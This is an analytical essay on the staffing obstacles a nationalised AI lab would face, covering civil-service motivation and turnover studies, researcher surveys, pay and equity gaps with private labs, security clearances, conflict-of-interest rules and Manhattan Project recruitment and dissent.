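Civil servants usually keep their jobs when a new president changes the mission. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023), Spenkuch, Teso and Xu used this to study motivation. They matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with lists of registered voters to identify the party affiliation of almost two million officials. About 80 percent of political appointees, whom a president or department head can choose and dismiss freely, were Democrats under Presidents Clinton and Obama, compared with about 30 percent under Bush and Trump. The share of Democrats among career civil servants hardly changed between presidents. Every administration therefore has many subordinates who support the other party.

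To see whether this affects how well people work, Spenkuch and colleagues studied procurement officers, who choose the government's suppliers and oversee their contracts. The study measures officers' performance by how far their contracts run over the original cost or deadline. It covers about 1.08 million contracts for services and construction between 2004 and 2019, handled by 15,187 officers. Like Stern's study of scientists, it compares each person with herself. It compares a Democratic officer's contracts under Obama with her own under Bush or Trump, so lasting differences in skill between Democrats and Republicans can't produce the result.

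On average, contracts cost 18.6 percent more than first agreed. The overrun was about 1.1 percentage points smaller when an officer's party held the White House. A political mismatch would therefore add about $11,000, on average, to the cost of a $1 million contract. This effect was about the same when Obama replaced Bush as when Trump replaced Obama, which suggests that the effect isn't due to one party or one unusual president.

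The effect came mostly from contracts worth at least $25,000, where it was 1.8 points. Among longer contracts, delays were also shorter when the officer and the president belonged to the same party. These are the contracts in which an officer's judgement and persistence matter most. Spenkuch and colleagues found no sign that officers got easier contracts, or more promotions for good work, under their own party's president.

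The researchers favour low morale as the explanation, though the evidence for it is less direct. That evidence comes from 5.6 million answers to a federal staff survey between 2006 and 2020. The survey is anonymous and doesn't ask about party, so the researchers used each person's sex, minority status and department to estimate how likely they were to be a Democrat. Staff who were more likely to be Democrats reported more effort, and more belief in their organisation's mission, when a Democrat was president. They also reported somewhat better feedback from their supervisors and more trust, so part of the effect may come from how managers treated them.

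The 6 percent increase in the average overrun is much smaller than the 43 percent loss of output among students who opposed their candidate in the election experiment, but the two figures measure different things. Contractors' mistakes, bad weather and changes of plan also cause overruns, so a large drop in an officer's effort could have only a small effect on cost. An officer's daily work also changes little with the president, and someone who buys cleaning services for a government building can dislike the administration and still want the building cleaned.

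A new government could change the purpose of a safety researcher's work, for example by shortening tests or adding a military customer. Her work also depends heavily on judgement, which makes it more like the complex contracts than the simple ones. Both points suggest a larger effect than the one among procurement officers. But the study leaves out the Department of Defense because its personnel data don't identify individuals, so the results don't show how staff at a military lab would react.

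### Who leaves after an election

In Besley and Ghatak's theory, a change of mission makes a worker leave if she has a good enough alternative. *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2016) examines which officials actually leave. It assumes that officials care about their pay, their agency's policies and their own influence over those policies. A new president can move policy away from what a senior official wants and also reduce her influence, because leaders tend to delegate less to people who disagree with them.

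Bolton and colleagues used the records of 3.5 million federal employees between 1988 and 2011, and counted a person as leaving in the last year she appears in the data. To measure disagreement, they used experts' ratings of agencies as liberal, conservative or neither. They counted an agency as mismatched if it was liberal under a Republican president or conservative under a Democrat. They compared departures across years and agencies, adjusting for age, length of service, occupation, local unemployment and lasting differences between agencies.

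The effect was clearest among the roughly 7,000 career members of the Senior Executive Service, the managers just below the political appointees. In an ordinary year, 7.7 percent of them left, compared with 9.3 percent in a new president's first year, a difference of about 110 people. A mismatch between agency and president increased departures further, mainly during the first three years. The table shows how the effects combine over three years for these managers.

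| Situation of the agency | Estimated share leaving within three years |
|---|---|
| High on the president's agenda, no new president, no mismatch | 19.8% |
| The same, with a new president in one of the years | 21.2% |
| The same, with a mismatch as well | 24.0% |
| New president, mismatch and low on the agenda | 25.9% |

Bolton and colleagues measured how high an agency was on the president's agenda by the share of the State of the Union address devoted to its field. A state AI lab would probably be high on any president's agenda. On their figures, a new president with opposing aims would raise departures among the lab's senior managers over three years from about 20 to 24 percent, so most of those who left would have left anyway.

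The workforce below the top was much more stable. Professional staff in the grades just under the senior executives were, if anything, slightly less likely to leave in a president's first year, perhaps because departures above them created openings for promotion. In a president's second term, senior managers in mismatched agencies became less likely to leave than those in other agencies. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the president's appointees may have come to trust these managers by then, or that people more willing to work with the administration had replaced those who left. The second explanation is consistent with Besley and Ghatak's prediction that the damage from a change of mission fades as the staff changes.

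Procurement officers and senior managers seem to respond differently to a change of president. Most officials stay, though some work a little less well, and those with the most influence are more likely to leave. A nationalised lab could likewise keep its total headcount steady while losing some of the few people able to run a safety programme.

Staff may be more likely to leave a nationalised lab than a federal agency. Officials often have long careers in government and generous pensions to look forward to, and they joined knowing that they would serve presidents of both parties. The lab's staff would not have agreed to that when they joined. Many could also find another job quickly, and Bolton and colleagues found that senior managers leave more often when local unemployment is low.

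These figures also leave out defence departments and people in classified jobs, so the study counts someone who moves from an ordinary agency to a secret one as having left government. If a new administration drew experienced staff into a classified AI project, they would appear to have left government for political reasons.

### What AI researchers said about governments and armies

In 2019, before the current AI boom, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that the respondents had a lot of trust in international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies and little trust in national militaries. They overwhelmingly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack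 targets without human control, but were much less opposed to other military uses such as logistics.

Only 524 people replied, about 17 percent of those invited. If 60 percent of respondents hold a view, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 10 to 93 percent, depending on what the others think. The extremes are unlikely, but people with strong feelings about the ethics of AI may well have been more willing to answer a survey about it.

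Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed 160 American AI professionals about the Pentagon in 2020. Most felt positive or neutral about working on projects it funded. Interesting problems and special resources attracted them, while the main deterrent was discomfort about how the military might use their work. With only 160 respondents, a result of 25 percent would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, even if the sample were perfectly random.

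The two results are compatible, because a researcher can distrust the military and still accept its money for a project she considers harmless. The surveys also sampled different groups. The first covered published researchers internationally, and the second covered professionals in the United States. Both suggest that how a state lab uses the technology matters more than its public ownership, so a civilian lab would face less resistance than a weapons programme.

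Both surveys were done before ChatGPT and before private labs took on military customers, so neither is a guide to opinion in 2026. A researcher who objects to military work may now object to her current employer as well as to a state lab, which gives her less reason to stay. The survey questions also covered governments and armies in general, not a state-owned frontier developer with its own safety team.

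### Why refusals may not predict behaviour

Survey respondents give up nothing by saying they would refuse a job. A researcher facing a real choice has to consider her salary, colleagues, family and other offers. In the election experiment, many students accepted a dollar a letter to help a candidate they opposed. Many federal officials stay in their jobs under presidents they voted against. If the state took over her lab, a researcher who had said she would never work for the government would have to quit to keep her word.

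People can also overstate their willingness to work for a state lab. Someone may support public control of AI in principle but turn down a post after seeing the salary and clearance forms. Signatures on open letters raise similar doubts, although people who sign by name at least put their reputations at stake. A better survey would describe a specific job, including its pay, publication rules and military role, and vary one feature at a time, as Sauermann and Roach did with publishing. Even their figures come from answers about hypothetical jobs, whereas Stern's come from real job offers.

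The average opinion in a large profession matters little to a single employer. If 80 percent of all AI researchers refused to work for a state lab, it could still hire its engineers from the other 20 percent. There are too few safety researchers for a lab to disregard refusals in the same way. If 60 percent of the roughly 620 counted in 2025 refused, about 250 would be left. A safety team of 100 would need two in every five of them, and not all of them would have the right skills.

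Safety researchers may also view a state-owned lab differently than other AI researchers do. Many chose their field because they fear a catastrophe, so they may be readier to accept state control, secrecy about dangerous findings and limits on commercial development. The same fear could make them more hostile to a government that wanted to win an AI race. A survey that asked only whether they trusted the government would also wrongly count as unwilling those who would join a lab they distrusted in order to make it safer.

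## Pay, security clearance and citizenship

In March 2026, Anthropic advertised for alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems behave as people intend, at a salary of $350,000 to $500,000 plus shares. Most US government agencies can't pay a researcher more than $197,200, which puts off people with better offers. An agency might also have to turn away researchers who would accept that salary, because they are foreign citizens or can't get a security clearance.

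### What private labs pay for safety work

*Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (Anthropic, 2026) advertises a post for ordinary research staff, not team leaders. Applicants need significant engineering experience and some familiarity with safety research, but not a doctorate. Anthropic offers to sponsor visas where it can and to match shares that employees give to charity.

Google DeepMind pays less for some safety work. *Google's DeepMind Quietly Hiring Nuclear Physicists* (Wilkins, 2026) describes an opening for specialists who would test whether AI models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The salary is $174,000 to $252,000 with a 15 percent bonus, or about $200,000 to $290,000 in total. Candidates need a doctorate in a field such as plasma physics, or equivalent experience, and must have worked with a US government lab. A state lab would want the same people, and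 the bottom of this salary range is below the federal ceiling.

Both ranges are far below the pay packages of more than $100 million that Meta reportedly offered a handful of star researchers in 2025. Meta wanted those people mainly to make its models more capable, so their offers are a poor guide to what a state lab would have to pay a safety team.

### Shares, and when staff can sell them

Shares can be worth much more than salary. When Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held equity worth $232 billion (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). The average is nearly $44 million each, but NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* (2026) cautions that this doesn't describe what each employee holds. The total combines options to buy 1.77 billion shares, at an average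 price of $2.91, with 1.03 billion restricted stock units, which turn into shares once an employee meets certain conditions. Many of these awards have not yet vested, so employees who leave would normally lose them.

The average is also misleading because early staff received their shares when the price was low. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026), so more than four in five of today's staff joined later. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* (2026) reports that the share price rose from $5.61 in March 2025 to $58.90 in May 2026. At the listing price of $83, a $1 million grant made at the March 2025 price would be worth about $14.8 million, and one made at the May 2026 price about $1.4 million.

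Anthropic's staff can't turn all of this into cash at once. They could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35 percent after the company's first results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most employees have to set the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many must then wait 60 days to sell. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* (2026) reports that investors with less than 0.5 percent of the company can start selling on 15 December, while the seven co-founders must keep most of their stock for a year.

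The price can also fall while they wait. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 and closed the following day at $88.30, and predicts that the release of more staff shares will push the price down further.

Palazzolo points out in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* that OpenAI had not yet gone public when Anthropic did. OpenAI's employees depend on sales that the company arranges, like the April sale in which Anthropic's staff and other holders sold about $4.66 billion of shares. DeepMind's staff can sell vested shares much more easily because Google's stock is publicly traded.

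### The government's ceiling and its exceptions

Most American officials are paid on the General Schedule, a scale of 15 grades with supplements for expensive cities. The law caps the total at level IV of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for senior political appointees. The Office of Personnel Management's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* puts level IV at $197,200. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's pay table for Dallas, *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW*, the top three steps of the highest grade all pay this amount, so an official who reaches the first of them gets no further raises for experience.

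Some agencies have replaced the grades with broader pay bands, which let managers raise a good recruit's salary faster, but the ceiling is usually the same. The top band for administrative staff in the Department of Commerce's *Special Pay Tables* (2026) also ends at $197,200. Annual raises won't close the gap with private labs either. Federal salaries rose by 1.0 percent in 2026 and location supplements stayed at their 2025 percentages, according to OPM's *January 2026 Pay Adjustments*.

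An agency can ask for permission to pay more for a critical post that it could not otherwise fill. The usual limit is level I of the Executive Schedule, or $253,100, though the president can approve a higher salary. Recruitment and retention bonuses are also limited, because an official's total pay for the year normally can't exceed level I.

Congress can allow much higher pay. Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious-disease scientist, earned over $400,000 a year under a special law for health researchers. A law setting up a state lab could include a similar exception, but legislators would have to defend paying AI researchers more than the president, who earns $400,000.

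Contractor-operated labs already have more freedom to set pay. In 2025, advertised salaries for experienced machine-learning staff at Los Alamos and Livermore, two national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, were mostly between about $130,000 and $250,000. The labs' budgets and habits limit these salaries more than the law does. The government will reimburse a contractor for each employee's pay up to a cap of more than $600,000, and it can make exceptions to the cap for scientists. A contractor could therefore match Anthropic's salary, though not its shares.

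Britain's AI Security Institute pays its most senior staff about as much as the top of the American scale. Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, an advert for a post at the institute, lists packages from £65,000 for junior staff to £145,000 (about $193,000) for the most senior. The institute exceeds normal civil-service pay by adding an allowance for technical skill, which made up more than half of the top package. It has since changed the split between salary and allowance but kept the range. It also pays 28.97 percent of base salary into a pension, which salary comparisons leave out.

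Other public research posts in Britain pay far less. The Alan Turing Institute (2026), the national institute for data science and AI, offered £45,505 to £51,465 for a two-year post that required eligibility for Developed Vetting, Britain's most thoroughclearance.

### What four years at a state lab would cost

In this illustrative calculation, a researcher can join Anthropic at $425,000 a year, the middle of its advertised range, or take a government job. Protos reports that Anthropic's board approved new stock units worth $5.8 billion in the months after June 2026. That is an average of about $1.1 million for each of its 5,300 employees, so the calculation includes a grant of that size. Most such awards vest over four years, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (2026). The figures exclude tax, raises, pensions and changes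 in the share price.

| Job | Salary and bonus over four years | Shares | Total | Less than Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, middle of range | $1.70m | $1.10m | $2.80m | – |
| Contractor-operated lab, if it paid $350,000 | $1.40m | none | $1.40m | $1.40m |
| US agency, critical post at level I | $1.01m | none | $1.01m | $1.79m |
| DeepMind nuclear post, middle of range | $0.98m | not stated | $0.98m | $1.82m |
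| US agency, ordinary ceiling | $0.79m | none | $0.79m | $2.01m |
| AI Security Institute, top package | $0.77m | none | $0.77m | $2.03m |

A new recruit who chose the agency would give up about $2 million, or 72 percent of what Anthropic would pay her. The DeepMind nuclear specialist would give up about $190,000 over four years, or 20 percent, plus any shares.

Someone already at Anthropic could lose more. If she received stock units worth $1 million in April, when the company valued its shares at $25.91, they were worth about $3.4 million by 20 November. Few would have vested, so moving to the agency could cost her around $4 million over the next four years. A state lab that matched her salary would still have to persuade her to give up those shares.

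The loss would matter less to a researcher with large savings. If the new recruit already had $20 million, four years at the agency would leave her with $20.8 million instead of $22.8 million before living costs, a difference of 9 percent. Anthropic's listing made many researchers rich, so it could help a state lab hire them.

The result is different for a researcher who plans to give most of her income away. If she kept $150,000 a year and donated the rest, her standard of living would be the same in either job, but she could donate $2.2 million from Anthropic and only about $190,000 from the agency. Protos reports that Anthropic also matches donated shares one for one for staff who received their offers since May 2024. If her whole grant qualified, charities would receive another $1.1 million, so they would lose about $3.1 million if she moved to the agency.

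At $200,000 a year each, that would pay for almost four nonprofit researchers for the full four years. A committed researcher might therefore turn the state lab down, as in Morduch and Szafarz's model. The matching programme is large enough to affect many such decisions. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Anthropic recorded a $2 billion expense for matching shares its employees had donated.

### Can a mission make up the difference?

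The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy centre, argues in *The National Security Case for Public AI* that the government could build AI systems with "a more affordable mission-driven staff". Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who has worked with government systems, calls this absurd. He says he believes in the public mission more than most people in the technology industry, but nobody could call staff at Meta or OpenAI affordable. He thinks training new experts wouldn't solve the problem because they would leave once they learned what companies would pay. He expects the government to keep losing talent until it offers competitive pay, a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best people.

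Neither side gives figures for how many researchers would accept a pay cut, or how large a cut. Stern's biologists accepted about a quarter less for permission to publish. If Anthropic's new recruit accepted the same percentage cut, she would still want $525,000 a year, more than twice the level I salary. To accept the ordinary agency salary, she would have to value the state lab's mission at about $500,000 a year more than that of Anthropic, which also presents itself as a safety organisation. For the DeepMind specialist, the difference would need to be only about $48,000 a year, plus the value of any shares.

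Lockwood is therefore probably right about a whole frontier lab, which would need many engineers with offers from rich companies. His argument is weaker for a safety team of a hundred. An agency could try to fill it with younger researchers, specialists from lower-paid fields and people who are already rich. It would struggle most to hire experienced researchers who are not yet rich.

### How a clearance works

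A researcher can get an American security clearance only if an employer that needs her to see classified information sponsors her, usually after offering her a job. She then fills in a long questionnaire about her homes, jobs, debts, drug use, relatives and foreign contacts. Investigators check records and, for top-secret access, interview her and people who know her. An adjudicator weighs the results against 13 government-wide guidelines and decides whether to grant the clearance. The Department of Energy has its own clearances for nuclear secrets, which many staff at Los Alamos and Livermore need.

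In late 2024, top-secret clearances took about eight months on average, excluding the slowest tenth of cases. Lower clearances are usually quicker, and an interim clearance can let a recruit start some work early. But a researcher with other offers may not wait. In the Mexican recruitment experiment, the government lost touch with many candidates in less than a month.

A citizen with foreign ties can still get a clearance. The adjudicator considers how close she is to relatives abroad and whether their government could pressure them to influence her, so parents in Canada are less of a problem than parents in China. An American with a second nationality doesn't have to give it up to get a clearance, but hiding it or entering the United States on the foreign passport would count against her.

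Federal law forbids agencies to give a security clearance to anyone who currently uses illegal drugs, including cannabis in states that allow it. Past use matters less the longer ago it was, and a written promise to abstain can help an applicant's case. Lying about drug use on the form often hurts an applicant more than the use itself. A researcher in California who uses cannabis legally under state law would have to stop before taking the job, and some researchers may not want to answer questions about drug use at all.

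Britain puts more weight on how long an applicant has lived in the country. The AI Security Institute post advertised in IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* requires Security Clearance, the level below Developed Vetting, and at least two years' residence in the United Kingdom. Candidates must also be willing to undergo Developed Vetting. A researcher who moved to Britain a year ago would not yet qualify, even if she already worked on safety at a private lab there.

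### How many people the rules would exclude

Foreign citizens can't hold an ordinary American clearance, even if they are permanent residents. An agency can give a foreigner with rare expertise limited access to secret information, but not to top-secret information. The civil service also reserves most permanent jobs for citizens, although agencies can make exceptions when no qualified citizen is available.

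These rules would exclude a large part of the AI workforce. In 2024 the think tank MacroPolo published figures on researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of those in roughly the top fifth who worked at American institutions, only about 37 percent had taken their first degree in the United States, while 38 percent had taken theirs in China.

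A first degree is only a rough guide to nationality. Some of the 63 percent who studied abroad have since become American citizens, and some of the 37 percent who studied in the United States came as foreign students. If a third of those who studied abroad have become citizens, about 42 percent of these leading researchers are not citizens. The share is about 47 percent if a quarter have and 32 percent if half have. A rule that every researcher needs a clearance would probably exclude between 30 and 50 percent of them, whatever their motives.

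The rule would also delay the people it didn't exclude. Under the middle estimate, 58 of every 100 researchers could apply, and 21 of those 58 would be naturalised citizens who may have close relatives abroad. Their cases would probably take longer than average, and adjudicators would refuse some.

The share of foreigners may be higher or lower among safety researchers than among authors at a large conference. If the shares were similar and 300 experienced safety researchers worked in the United States, 174 of them could apply under the middle estimate. A state lab that wanted 100 would have to hire more than half of those eligible.

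A takeover would affect foreign staff even more directly. They work on the newest models at private labs, often on employer-sponsored visas. If the government classified that work, they would lose access to it, and those on work visas might soon have to leave the country. Some could join a foreign competitor.

### Keeping most safety work unclassified

A state lab could limit this damage by requiring clearances only for the work that needs them. For example, the people DeepMind hires for its nuclear post will design tests that are "demonstrably unclassified", using ordinary scientific problems that resemble weapons problems. A model that solves a difficult public problem in plasma physics might also be able to help with a secret one, so researchers can measure the danger without handling weapons designs.

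The weakness of this method is that only someone with a clearance can check whether the public problem is a good substitute. The lab would need a small cleared team to compare the two and tell the other researchers whether their tests were too easy or too hard. Work on interpretability and training methods would seldom involve weapons secrets, so most foreign researchers could do it. But the lab would also have to protect its model weights from foreign spies, and that alone might lead a nervous government to allow access only to citizens. Export rules can cause a similar problem, because showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California can legally count as exporting it.

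Contractor-operated labs can more easily hire foreigners for unclassified work because their staff are not civil servants. But since 2025, a law has generally barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public parts of the nuclear-weapons labs unless the Department of Energy grants a waiver. A state lab at one of these sites would have trouble employing many of the Chinese researchers in MacroPolo's figures.

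### Short stays and secondments

A researcher who doesn't want a civil service career might still work in government for a year or two. In December 2025, the Office of Personnel Management announced a Tech Force that would bring technologists into government for about two years, at salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000. Direct-hire authority can also speed up ordinary hiring by letting agencies skip some of the normal competition, but it doesn't raise the salary.

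Universities and many nonprofits can lend staff to a federal agency for up to four years and keep paying their salaries. This allows academics to earn more than the federal pay ceiling, but the scheme doesn't cover companies, so Anthropic and Google could not lend researchers in this way. Nor can a company or a rich donor top up a federal employee's salary, because the law forbids outside payment for government work. Where private labs can second staff to government, as they may be able to in Britain, a researcher who expects to return to her company has a reason not to embarrass it.

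Agencies can also hire temporary experts by the day. *2026 Expert and Consultant Daily Wages*, from NIST, the government's standards institute, recommends paying the lowest rate in each grade but allows higher rates to match an expert's private-sector pay. The highest rate listed is $629.84 a day, while a researcher on $425,000 a year earns about $1,630 per working day. She might accept the lower rate for a month of testing, but an agency could hardly run a permanent safety programme this way.

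### Conflicts of interest

Owning shares in an AI company can keep a researcher out of government work even if she doesn't mind the salary. A federal employee commits a crime if she takes a substantial part in a decision that she knows would affect her own finances or those of her spouse or minor children. The exemptions for listed shares cover holdings worth tens of thousands of dollars at most. A former Anthropic employee who still owned $5 million of its stock could not test its models for the government, even if she knew them better than any of her colleagues did. She might also have to stay out of decisions about Anthropic's competitors.

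She could solve this by selling her shares. If ethics officials require the sale, they can let her defer capital gains tax if she puts the money into government bonds or diversified funds. But Anthropic's selling restrictions also cover former employees, and some shares will stay locked up well into 2027. A former OpenAI employee might have to wait for the company to arrange a sale. Until they sold, both would have to avoid the work the government most wanted them for. An agency can waive the rule when a holding is too small to affect someone's judgement, but it could hardly argue this about millions of dollars.

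Officials paid above a certain salary count as "senior employees" and can't lobby their former agency for a year after leaving. FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* puts the threshold at $197,200 for 2026. Location supplements don't count towards it, so the restriction would mostly affect researchers hired on special rates above the normal pay ceiling. They could still return to technical work at a private lab, but couldn't represent that lab before their former agency during that year.

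Nationalisation would remove some of these conflicts, because researchers would no longer own shares in the lab once the government had bought them all. Paying researchers for their shares immediately in cash would also remove a strong financial reason to stay, while making the payments depend on continued employment would keep some in jobs they no longer wanted.

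## Earlier secret government projects

In 1943 the US government had to staff Los Alamos, the secret laboratory in New Mexico that designed the first atomic bombs. Its scientific director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, could offer physicists roughly what they already earned, so pay was less of an obstacle than it would be for a state AI lab today. Many of them objected to working under army orders, but hardly any objected to building the bomb while Germany might build one first. Some later questioned the bomb's purpose.

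### Recruiting for Los Alamos

According to Seidel's short history of the lab's first months, *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost*, Oppenheimer could not tell recruits what they would be making, where they would live or how long the job would last. Many of the people he wanted were already doing secret war work, such as radar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) or plutonium research in Chicago, so they could work against the same enemy without joining him. In Besley and Ghatak's model, an employer can't pay less for a mission that its rivals also offer. Likewise, Oppenheimer couldn't win these people over by appealing to the war effort alone.

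Oppenheimer's easiest recruits were physicists at Princeton whose project had just closed. Their leader, Robert Wilson, compared them to professional soldiers with nothing to do, and they signed up together. After their former boss complained, James Conant, who oversaw much of the government's war research, said he would speak to employers himself before Oppenheimer approached their staff. If a scientist hesitated, Conant or General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the bomb project, wrote to tell him how much the war effort needed his sacrifice. Few private employers could make such an appeal, and a government would find it hard to make in peacetime.

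Oppenheimer set out to recruit 33 physicists and got 15. Some of the other 18 were not free to choose. Oppenheimer (1942) named Robert Bacher and Franz Kurie among three men whom nobody on his existing staff could replace. Bacher came, but Kurie's director at Berkeley refused to release him. Therefore, 15 out of 33 is a poor measure of how many physicists objected to the work.

Pay did little to draw scientists to Los Alamos. A collection of documents from Los Alamos National Laboratory includes the wartime salary scale. Scientists who moved from other government research contracts kept their salary but lost their subsistence allowance. Others came from universities and earned $200 to $400 a month, depending on degree and experience. A new PhD started at $280, less than the best-paid technicians earned. Oppenheimer asked for his own salary to be cut by about a quarter, or just over $200 a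 month, because he didn't think war work should raise his income. The university official responsible saw no reason to reduce his salary.

Few of the physicists at Los Alamos gave up high pay to work there, though they did sacrifice comfort and freedom. Their choice is therefore not evidence that a mission can make up for the pay an AI researcher would lose by choosing a federal agency over a private lab.

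### Uniforms and open seminars

Groves wanted the scientists to become army officers, and Oppenheimer at first agreed. In January 1943 Oppenheimer met Bacher, Isidor Rabi (deputy director of the MIT radar laboratory) and two other physicists at a New York hotel. Seidel recounts that Bacher was "horrified" to learn of the plan. He and Rabi thought that military control would cause friction and damage morale. Their main objection was that if a superior officer gave an order on a scientific question, the whole lab would have to obey it.

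Oppenheimer warned Conant that physicists would act together. If the lab was military, he said, he would lose the men from MIT, and others who had already agreed to come might change their minds. A few respected scientists could therefore bargain for everyone. A state AI lab might face similar pressure, since there are few experienced safety researchers and many of them know each other.

The two sides compromised by keeping the lab civilian until at least January 1944, after which the scientific staff would become officers. Bacher accepted a post and at the same time submitted a resignation that would take effect the day the lab became military. This protected him against a change in the lab's mission, and it probably gave Groves a reason to keep the lab civilian. Groves never raised the matter again. Rabi still refused to join, but offered half his time as an unpaid consultant. Since he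 stayed away even after the army had given up its main demand, military status can't have been his only objection.

The University of California ran Los Alamos under a government contract, the first example of the contractor-operated form. Scientists could deal with a university about salaries and working conditions. When Oppenheimer wanted to hire trained couples, for instance, the university's president waived a rule against employing a husband and wife in the same department.

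Groves also wanted compartmentalisation, a security rule that let people learn only what their jobs required. Oppenheimer thought this had already delayed the work. In *Oppenheimer's Invitation to Fermi* (1943), he proposed a three-week conference at which physicists could discuss the whole problem. The lab later held a weekly colloquium for scientific staff. The lab's official historian, David Hawkins, wrote that the colloquium did less to spread information than to maintain a sense of common effort and responsibility.

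This openness didn't extend to the project's other sites. John Manley, a physicist at Los Alamos, had to write to Groves to get information from Oak Ridge, the site in Tennessee, explaining that his colleagues couldn't divide a small amount of plutonium between experiments without knowing when more would arrive. Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's deputy, resigned over compartmentalisation. A tester at a state AI lab who wasn't allowed to know how a model had been trained would have a similar problem, and neither a good salary nor a shared mission would solve it.

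Inside the lab, the scientists had more power than the organisation chart implied. In September 1944 William Parsons, a naval captain who led the weapon's engineering, asked for clearer authority. Oppenheimer answered that he could not delegate a power he didn't have, because he would not make a decision that the lab's competent scientists opposed. This gave the scientists a veto over the bomb's design but no say in how the government would use it.

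### Why Rotblat left and most stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team in 1944 to stop Germany from being first to build the bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay he wrote about 40 years later, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. Late that year it became clear that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, so Rotblat asked to leave. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

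Rotblat later asked why others with the same motive had stayed. The most common answer was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and others feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

In Besley and Ghatak's terms, Rotblat lost most of his reason to want the project to succeed when the German threat ended, while a colleague motivated by curiosity lost much less. A safety researcher could join a state lab to prevent a disaster and, after the lab's aims changed, stay because the models fascinated her. Her manager would be wrong to conclude from this that she approved of the new aims.

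Secrecy hid Rotblat's reason for leaving Los Alamos. The head of intelligence there had a file of allegations that Rotblat planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that security agents had invented conversations in it, and the intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland, so his colleagues could not learn from his example, and a count of resignations by stated reason would have listed his as a family matter.

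Rotblat's account may also be too simple. *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (Brown, 2025) calls the circumstances of his departure "far more complicated" than his version, though no less noble. James Chadwick, who led the British team, saw clear advantages for British physics in having him back at Liverpool. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that documents in the archive contradict some of what he wrote. It also describes him as the only scientist to walk out of the Manhattan Project. Historians have had good reason to study his papers, since he later shared the Nobel Peace Prize, but a technician who quietly quit for similar reasons would probably have left no trace.

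### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

Most of the wartime dissent came from the project's laboratory in Chicago. According to CERN Courier, its scientists had solved their main problems by 1945 and worked at a gentler pace than those at Los Alamos, so they had time to discuss what would happen after the war. In early June, their director, Arthur Compton, told them about the government's deliberations on the bomb, and a committee under the physicist James Franck responded within days.

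Franck, Hughes and colleagues wrote in *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* that fear of a German bomb had been the main reason American scientists started the work. Germany had surrendered in May. The group warned that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement and set off an arms race. They proposed instead demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of other countries.

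The government asked four leaders of the project, Oppenheimer, Compton, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, to advise on the question. They rejected a demonstration and, according to the Nuclear Museum, saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The dissenters thus got a hearing, but from people who had spent years trying to make the bomb work. Military censors later inked out parts of the dissenters' report, even in the copy in the National Archives.

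In July, Farrington Daniels polled 150 of the Chicago scientists at Compton's request. His memo, *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (1945), gives the votes for each of five options.

| What to do with the bomb | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use it in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
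| Demonstrate it in America to Japanese representatives, then offer another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate it publicly but don't use it in the war | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it secret and don't use it in the war | 3 | 2% |

Both sides could claim a majority, because about 87 percent chose an option that eventually allowed full military use, while 85 percent chose an option other than immediate use for the greatest military effect. The most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", could mean an explosion over open country or an attack on a town. A survey of safety researchers at a state lab could be just as easy to misread if it asked only whether they supported the project.

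Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, had complained in 1942 that his colleagues were too complacent and warned that a German bomb would be a disaster for the world. On 17 July 1945, he and 69 others signed *A Petition to the President of the United States*, which was meant to prevent the bomb's use against Japan. Drafts also circulated at Oak Ridge, and the Nuclear Museum puts the number of signatures across all drafts between 65 and 150. Neither President Truman nor the secretary of war saw the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima, according to the introduction to the museum's copy, *Szilard Petition*.

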